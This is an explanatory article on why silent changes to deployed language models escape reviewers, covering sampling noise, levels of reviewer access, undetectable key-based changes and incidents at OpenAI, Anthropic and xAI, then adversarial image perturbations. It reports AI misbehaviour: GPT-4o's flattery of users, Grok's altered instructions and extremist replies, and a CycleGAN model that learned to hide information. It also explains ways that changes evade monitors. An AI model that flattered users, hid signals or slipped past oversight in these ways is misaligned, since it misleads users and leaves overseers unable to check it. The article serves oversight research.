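# Model updates that people cannot perceive, and what they mean for oversight

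## Model updates, reviewers and three kinds of invisibility

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Most people use one over the internet, through a company (the provider) that runs it on its own machines. The provider can change the model at any time and often keeps the old name when it does. It may swap in a different model, or just round the numbers inside the old one more coarsely. Many changes alter the text so slightly that no reader would notice. This is a problem for oversight because a safety test describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns that within a month of a model passing such a test, a different one can be running under the same name.

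A model update is any change to what a provider serves under a model's name. A reviewer is anyone who ought to notice an update, whether a user, a developer's tester, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Outside programs use an interface called an API to send requests to an endpoint, which is the address of a named model. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that are set during training and determine its behaviour.

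### From prompt to token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it uses its weights to compute one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

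The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the top-scoring token more likely, and at $T=0$ the software always picks that token. A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability at $T=1$. Some providers return logprobs along with the text.

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary, and a user asks it to suggest a day for a meeting. An update lowers one score by 0.05 and raises another by 0.05. At $T=1$ the effect is this:

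| Token | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 2.00 | 1.95 | 66.5% | 64.6% |
| Wednesday | 1.00 | 1.05 | 24.5% | 26.2% |
| Friday | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.0% | 9.2% |

Someone who asks once gets a day of the week, which would have been a normal answer before the update too. Asking a hundred times barely helps, because the old version answers "Tuesday" about 67 times and the new one about 65, while chance alone moves the count up or down by about five. A reviewer needs roughly 9,200 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift in Tuesday's share, at a 5% risk of false alarm. At temperature zero, no number of answers is enough, because both versions reply "Tuesday" every time.

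The logprob of "Tuesday", on the other hand, has moved from −0.408 to −0.438. If logprobs were exact, a single query before the update and another after it would settle the matter. (Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so each one carries more evidence than a single word does. It also has far more ways to vary.)

### What providers change

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, list new versions, variants of a different size and changes of numerical precision among the updates that providers make silently. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add system prompts, serving software and hardware. Sorted by what happens to the weights, the main kinds are these:

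| Update | What the provider does | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new examples | Changed |
| Replacement | Serves a newer, smaller or distilled model (one trained on another model's outputs) | Replaced |
| Quantization | Stores the weights at lower precision to save money | Rounded |
| System prompt | Edits the standing instructions that precede the user's text | Untouched |
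| Sampling rule | Alters the temperature or the way the software draws tokens | Untouched |
| Routing | Sends some requests to other servers or models | Untouched, but the user may reach a different set |
| Serving software or hardware | Installs new libraries or chips | Untouched |

A reviewer who confirmed that the weights file was byte-for-byte identical would miss everything in the lower half of the table. A provider can also change the model behind an unchanged name. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a 14-billion-weight one from a different series, according to the changelog that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

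### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. At any temperature above zero the software draws tokens at random, so the same prompt yields different text.

The rest comes from the way computers round the numbers they store, which means the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

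The effect can change the text a model writes. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that temperature-zero outputs also vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, and that they vary much less with 32-bit arithmetic.

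Knowing how large this noise is would be useful to a reviewer who can see probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times on several open models and four kinds of chip. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%, but roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The scores behind these probabilities varied by about the same amount whatever the probability. Softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, causes the difference because a small change in a score has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1 and a larger effect in between. With two tokens, changing one score by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only 0.1.

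"Tuesday", at 66.5%, is in the sensitive range. A two-point shift in a single reading could come from the update or from heavy load at the data centre. Even a reviewer with logprobs therefore has to average repeated readings and know how much the unchanged model's readings vary. Kaplan calls the check for this variation a null test. It compares two samples from the same model to see whether the difference is zero, as it should be.

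### Who reviews, and what they can see

Reviewers can have roughly three levels of access to a model. With output-only access, a reviewer sees the text the model produces. Probability access adds logprobs, the log probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Full access includes the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input.

Researchers mostly describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they use "grey-box" in different ways. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for access to logprobs, some internal activity and fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that deploys somebody else's model. Such a company may have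 a complete record of its own traffic but no logprobs.

The provider's own staff have full access, or can get it. Users and developers outside the company get the output text and sometimes logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of the 710 that responded returned logprobs. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with output-only access and needs the provider's cooperation for anything deeper. Outside evaluators who test models before release often have no better access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access as dependent on the developer's discretion.

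Evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Longer evaluations have a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, and the version tested may differ from the one users get.

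The same paper suggests that output-only access might suffice when a developer releases a minor update. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce effort, but at that point only the developer's own staff are in a position to know whether the update is minor. If they label it wrongly, reviewers have to discover the mistake with access to only the model's outputs.

### Three kinds of invisibility

People say that a change is "undetectable" and mean quite different things by it.

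An update is imperceptible if people who look at the outputs do not notice it. The Tuesday update is imperceptible, and so is the effect of an attack that Dima and colleagues describe, in which text slipped into a prompt shifts the overall sentiment of a model's responses while each response looks unaltered on its own. Because this definition covers only what people notice, a computer might still detect an imperceptible update by counting features of the outputs.

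An update is statistically undetectable if no test can distinguish it from no change with the number of samples available. The Tuesday update is undetectable with 100 answers but becomes detectable somewhere in the thousands. The term therefore means little without a sample size and a level of access. Access mattered in an experiment by Chauvin and colleagues, who deleted some of the weights of small open models and gave each detection method ten samples per prompt. An established test on the text worked reliably only when about half the weights were gone, whereas their own test on logprobs worked with one weight in 1,024 gone.

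An update is computationally undetectable if no feasible computation can distinguish it from no change without a secret key, however many samples there are. For example, a provider could stop drawing tokens with true random numbers and instead use numbers that a cryptographic function computes from a key and the preceding text. Every token would keep its old probability. Anyone with the key could recompute the numbers and check that the text follows them. Without the key, a reviewer would have to tell the function's output from true randomness, and cryptographers design such functions to make that infeasible. Some watermarks, which are patterns that a key holder can find in a text, work similarly. A computer with unlimited time could find the pattern by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Undetectability therefore depends on the unproven assumption that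 there is no shortcut for detecting the pattern without the key.

An update can be invisible in one of these ways and obvious in another, so the three kinds don't form a scale from easier to harder to see. For example, an update might make a model answer one odd phrase with a stream of abuse. Any reader would notice that answer. But if the phrase turns up in one request in a million, a reviewer who samples 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, which makes the change statistically undetectable at that sample size.

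### Whether a model has changed, and what the change does

The whole subject involves two questions, whether the model has changed and what the change does, and answering one does not answer the other.

A test can correctly detect that something has changed without showing whether the change matters. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change at one endpoint where the tokens were different but the probabilities were the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Their method raises the same sort of alarm for that as for a new model.

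An experiment by Kaplan shows the opposite problem. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Readings of the model's activations shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but up to a share of three-quarters its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. The change appeared in its answers only at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily too. A reviewer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed the model. Because the model is small and the drift was induced deliberately, the experiment does not estimate how often commercial updates behave this way, but it shows that whether answers look the same can depend on a setting that operators routinely change to save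 money.

Confusion between the two questions goes back to the study that made the topic well known. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study also included something close to a null test, using an opinion survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed between repeated runs of the same version on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, but differed between the two versions on 27%. The models had therefore changed, but many readers also concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Normal Tech's newsletter reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed that. The first version of the study had tested only primes. The reply found that, on 500 composite numbers,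 the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", which is a change in default answer rather than a loss of skill. The revised study mixed primes and composites and still found the fall to 51.1%. However, its composites included even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to spot, whereas the newsletter had excluded numbers with small factors. That difference probably explains much of the remaining disagreement about how good the March version had been.

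OpenAI had labelled those two versions with different dates, so the study did not test whether outsiders could catch an unannounced change. Researchers have since built cheap continuous monitors to detect such changes, including the 2025 logprob test and a 2026 text-only method from Chauvin and colleagues that costs about $0.52 per endpoint for a year of hourly checks.

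## What people noticed and missed when deployed models changed

Automated monitors are still rare, so noticing that a model has changed is mostly left to people. Chauvin and colleagues cite two failures from 2025 as part of their case for building such monitors. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of its Claude models' answers for weeks, and xAI ran its chatbot Grok three times on instructions that the company later disowned. A third case, an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, is the most informative about professional testers, because OpenAI published the results of its pre-release checks. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which wrote their accounts afterwards and had reputations to protect.

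### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

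The problem arose in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, the training software scores them using several reward signals, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's longer account, several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

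Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, and the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

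The A/B test was poorly suited to revealing problems with the training. It measured approval, partly by counting thumbs up and thumbs down, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win more of that same approval. People in the trial also showed which answers they liked rather than reviewing the model, and someone can enjoy flattery without noticing that there is more of it than before.

The testers did better than the metrics, which suggests that people can be useful detectors. It's hard to say how much better they did, because OpenAI does not report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. (It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it could probably compare them.) If testers find something slightly off about every new version, their unease about this one is weak evidence. Their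 unease was also vague, which makes it easy to overrule when the metrics look good. They noticed only that the model had changed, roughly in its tone, and not how the change would affect someone who came to it angry or in doubt.

After the rollout, OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle updates too, and to let qualitative doubts block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

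### Faults in Claude that took weeks to find

Anthropic's trouble in August 2025 lasted much longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces it to overlapping faults in the systems that serve its models, which left the weights unchanged:

| Fault | Active in 2025 | What users could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; fixes began on 4 September | Worse answers, repeatedly for some people |
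| Misconfigured servers gave high probability to tokens that did not belong | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | From late August; rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | The same prompt might work once and fail the next time |

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

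For its first 24 days, the misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share grew only after 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and by then Anthropic was opening its investigation or had already opened it. The share peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Accounts of the episode tend to quote that peak, and Chauvin and colleagues put it next to the weeks when the problem went undetected, which makes the reviewers look worse than they were.

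A fault in 0.8% of requests is very hard to find with an ordinary evaluation. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right and the tester draws new questions each time, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. Even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. The real loss was probably smaller because, as Anthropic notes, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault might not have stood out even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted. If misrouting cut accuracy on those requests from 80% to 70%, the overall score would drop by 1.6 points. Anthropic was also not running its quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, where the misrouting happened.

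Users were on the live systems all day, but their reports contradicted one another. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%, so a developer using Google's platform could accurately have reported no problem. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

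People missed the stray characters for a different reason. Any reader would notice a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, but few people received one, and the fault lasted eight days. A simple program can check every answer for unexpected characters, and Anthropic has since added such tests to its deployment process.

Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to the programming tool:

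- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, to cut delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save computation by clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
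- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. This made the model's programming worse, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for engineers to reproduce. The cap on length passed weeks of internal testing, but one of the broader evaluations Anthropic ran during its investigation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company's communications had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

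Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so an outside monitor sending it test prompts would have correctly found no change, even though the people complaining about Claude Code were also right.

### Grok's altered instructions

Grok replies to people in public on the social network X. Altered instructions reached its users three times in 2025.

In February an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns xAI, of spreading misinformation. Users found the line by reading the prompt, which xAI makes public, and the company then removed it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, took this as a sign that open prompts work. He has a point, because Grok's answers alone would have revealed much less, since an answer that leaves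 out some sources looks like any other.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company then promised safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok without a review. People noticed the change quickly because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. If it had done so only when asked about South Africa, people would have needed to know how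 it used to answer to notice the change.

The July change was the most visible. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok added old instructions to its prompt, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". US lawmakers wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that it repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the bot.

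According to xAI's statement, reproduced in full in *Groks instructies*, the company runs many evaluations on each new version of the underlying model before connecting it to Grok, but this update did not change the model. xAI says it also tests other changes to Grok, and it does not explain how this one got through. To find the cause, staff tried removing parts of the instructions. They blamed three lines, including the one about tone.

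xAI had also changed the published prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Anyone could have read that line in the published prompt, but not necessarily the instructions that other software attached later, so publishing a prompt helps reviewers only if it is the whole prompt that the model receives.

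People discovered the May and July changes to Grok within hours but took weeks to discover the faults in Claude. This was partly because Grok's replies were more shocking and partly because they were public. Many people could see and compare the same odd answers, whereas someone using Claude sees only their own conversations.

All these cases are on record because somebody noticed them. Unnoticed changes may well be common, given that Chauvin and colleagues detected 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at one provider, Fireworks.

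### Reports of a decline that did not happen

People also see changes that are not there. In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs the programming benchmark BridgeBench, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse. The model's accuracy on a test for made-up answers had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier figure came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30 (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*). On the six tasks common to both runs, Calcraft put the scores at 87.6% and 85.4%, with most of the difference due to a single fabrication. These scores must use a different measure from the leaderboard's accuracy. BridgeMind had not repeated its runs, so it had no null test for comparison.

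Claude Code users had real grounds for complaint that same spring, so the suspicion was partly right, although BridgeMind's comparison was bad evidence for it. Okoth also cites better evidence, an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions in which the depth of the model's reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February. That timing doesn't quite fit Anthropic's account, in which the first of three changes came on 4 March. An earlier feature that let the model adjust how much it reasoned may partly explain the discrepancy.

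People's standards can also rise while a model stays the same. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) finds that these votes became more common for the same pairs of models, and attributes this to rising standards. The paper checks whether people had started asking harder questions by controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and by repeating the analysis on easy single questions in English. It also checks whether website redesigns were responsible by looking for the trend within the periods between them.

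The models themselves might have got worse, so the paper repeats the analysis on dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on models whose weights anyone can download. A date in a model's name shows only that the provider claims the model hasn't changed. Public weights are better evidence that a model is the same, although the software that runs it can still change.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) offered the same idea, which it called habituation, as a possible explanation for the complaints about Claude that April. Anthropic acknowledged the three changes within about a week. Habituation may have added to the complaints, but anyone who dismissed them for that reason would have been wrong.

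Users' own habits can change too. In autumn 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its programming tool, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no conclusive evidence of a large fault. More sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and performance falls with each summary. People were also connecting more outside tools. The team did find some small faults, including slightly worse performance on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages partway through an answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

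A count of complaints mixes all these causes together. Suppose people send a model a million requests a day and complain about one in 1,000, so there are 1,000 complaints a day. A fault spoils 0.8% of requests, and users complain about one in 100 of the spoiled ones. That adds about 70 complaints a day. A viral post that makes everyone 10% more likely to complain adds 100. The number of complaints unrelated to the fault also changes with other publicity, the number of users and their expectations. If that number were steady, chance would move the daily count by only about 32, and the fault would stand out within a few days.

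A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to reach a conclusion. Investigators also have to run the same prompts repeatedly on both versions or trace individual complaints to their causes. The Codex team, for example, rebuilt its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

The team still missed a fault in Codex's command-line program. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch traces it to a release of 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. The fault went unexplained until 8 January 2026, when johnzfitch reported its cause to OpenAI, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce the problem.

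## Image changes too small to see

People who missed the faults in Claude had often seen only a few bad answers and had no earlier ones to compare them with. Some changes would escape people even if they saw both versions side by side. Researchers first described such changes precisely in images, where an alteration too faint to see can make a computer program mislabel a picture. An alteration designed to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

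A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a model that turns these numbers into a label, such as "school bus". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to the numbers that would make a classifier give a wrong label they had chosen. With the classifier AlexNet, the average change over 64 pictures was about 0.65% of the brightness range, or less than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The altered pictures they printed looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

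The same researchers compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. The pattern of a change evidently mattered much more than its size. Calculated changes averaging about 6% of the brightness range cut the classifiers' accuracy to zero, while random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time.

### Why many tiny changes add up

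Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with some simple arithmetic. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may move each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each input then adds $\epsilon|w_i|$ to the score. If $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the total change is

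$$\Delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Let $\epsilon$ be 1/255, which is one level on a scale where full brightness is 1, and let $m$ be 0.01. The score can then move by (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9. If the classifier chooses between two labels and the score is the gap between them, softmax turns a score of 3 into a probability of 95% for the right label. Changing every colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score reduces it to −2.9 and the probability to 5%.

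If the attacker moved each value up or down at random instead, most of the effects would cancel. The score would typically move by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015, and the 95% would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The calculated change moves the score about 388 times as far, although it changes no colour value by a larger amount. This advantage grows with the size of the image.

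Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. A faint pattern that lines up with the model's weights can affect the output more than much stronger patterns that do not.

Modern classifiers are more complicated than a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same approach to work. Their method calculates whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. In their best-known example, changing each colour value by about one level made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

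This explanation is incomplete, however. The networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The network therefore does not act as a single weighted sum along that path. The arithmetic still shows why limiting the change to each pixel does little to limit the total effect.

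*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models that accept images also have this weakness, though they are less vulnerable when developers build in an image component already trained to resist attacks.

### What "imperceptible" means

When researchers call a perturbation imperceptible, they usually mean that no colour value in the image has changed by more than a fixed amount. They have seldom checked whether people can see the change. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured the size of an attack by how much it changed pixel values. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no evidence that this measure matched human sight.

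The standard limit is 8/255, or 8 levels out of 255, which *Auto-ART* (2026) traces to a benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. On larger photographs, people can usually see a change of that size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people five versions of each of ten bird photographs: the original and copies with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. They asked whether each picture had been altered. People almost always missed the one-level changes, spotted the four-level changes more than half the time, and spotted over 80% of the eight-level changes.

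A one-level change still cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%. Some changes that people miss can therefore ruin a classifier's performance, but they are smaller than the maximum the standard benchmark allows. The participants had seen examples of altered pictures and knew what to look for, so someone glancing at a photograph would probably miss more.

On CIFAR-10, changes within the limit can alter what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes eight-level perturbations as imperceptible. In its small human study, though, people judged that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their original labels, such as "horse".

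No single limit would solve this, because visibility depends on where the change is. Sen and colleagues asked people to increase an alteration step by step until they could just notice it, and analysed the results from the 42 who passed their attention checks. The median person noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 levels when the values were scattered over a photograph of a cat, and at 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes. A formula that counts only how many values change, and by how much, cannot account for this difference. It also overrates some harmless changes, such as a slight rotation, which changes many colour values by a large amount but which, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, people can hardly notice.

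The change in the original panda demonstration seems to have been too small to see. When Sen and colleagues applied the same kind of attack to a panda photograph, people noticed it at an average of about four levels per colour value, well above the single level in the original.

Some newer attacks drop the pixel limit and try to make changes that look natural, such as recolouring a wall. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six of them on 346 people, who rated pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All six failed to pass as unmodified. Even the least noticeable attack scored −0.52 on average, against 0.59 for the unaltered pictures in the same experiment, and it fooled the target classifier only 8% of the time. That classifier had been trained to resist attacks, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. The researchers also tried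 GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for human reviewers. It correctly flagged about 90% of the pictures from four of the attacks, but only 29% of those from the attack that people found hardest to spot.

### Small effects on people's choices

A change that people fail to notice might still influence them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by showing 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and asking them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had altered some pictures so that a group of ten classifiers would choose the wrong label. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but removed nearly all its effect on classifiers.

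People made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the upside-down ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each group, and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the label that the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

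In this experiment, the researchers deliberately made the perturbations large enough to notice, at 32 levels or more, so the results do not show that invisible changes affect people. People with unlimited time generally labelled the pictures correctly. Some of the mistakes may have happened because the perturbation covered useful parts of the picture, as Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge.

Their later experiments used changes of only 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. They asked either which version looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. With changes of two levels, people's choices matched the classifiers' prediction 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The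 choices of a classifier not used to make the pictures matched it 85.3% of the time.

An effect of two percentage points is far too small for people to notice in their own choices but statistically detectable across a crowd, the same distinction used for model updates. An experimenter would need about 4,900 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

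*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with classifiers on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled which pictures and answers they offered. People had partly been guessing from superficial features such as colour. This objection is weaker for the cat-and-truck experiment, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question, which a general preference for one picture could not explain.

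Larger changes can have much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, created perturbations using classifiers trained to resist attacks. At the largest size they focused on, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same overall size from ordinary classifiers had almost no effect on people. A perturbation of this size, if spread evenly over the picture, would change each colour value by roughly 20 levels, so this is not evidence about changes too faint to see.

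### A hidden signal that training rewarded

In these studies, people deliberately designed the perturbations. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a model that learned to hide information although no one designed it to. CycleGAN converts images from one style to another. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and a second turned maps back into photographs.

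The researchers noticed that the second network restored details that the map did not seem to contain. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. When the researchers boosted the contrast in areas of the map that looked blank, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern.

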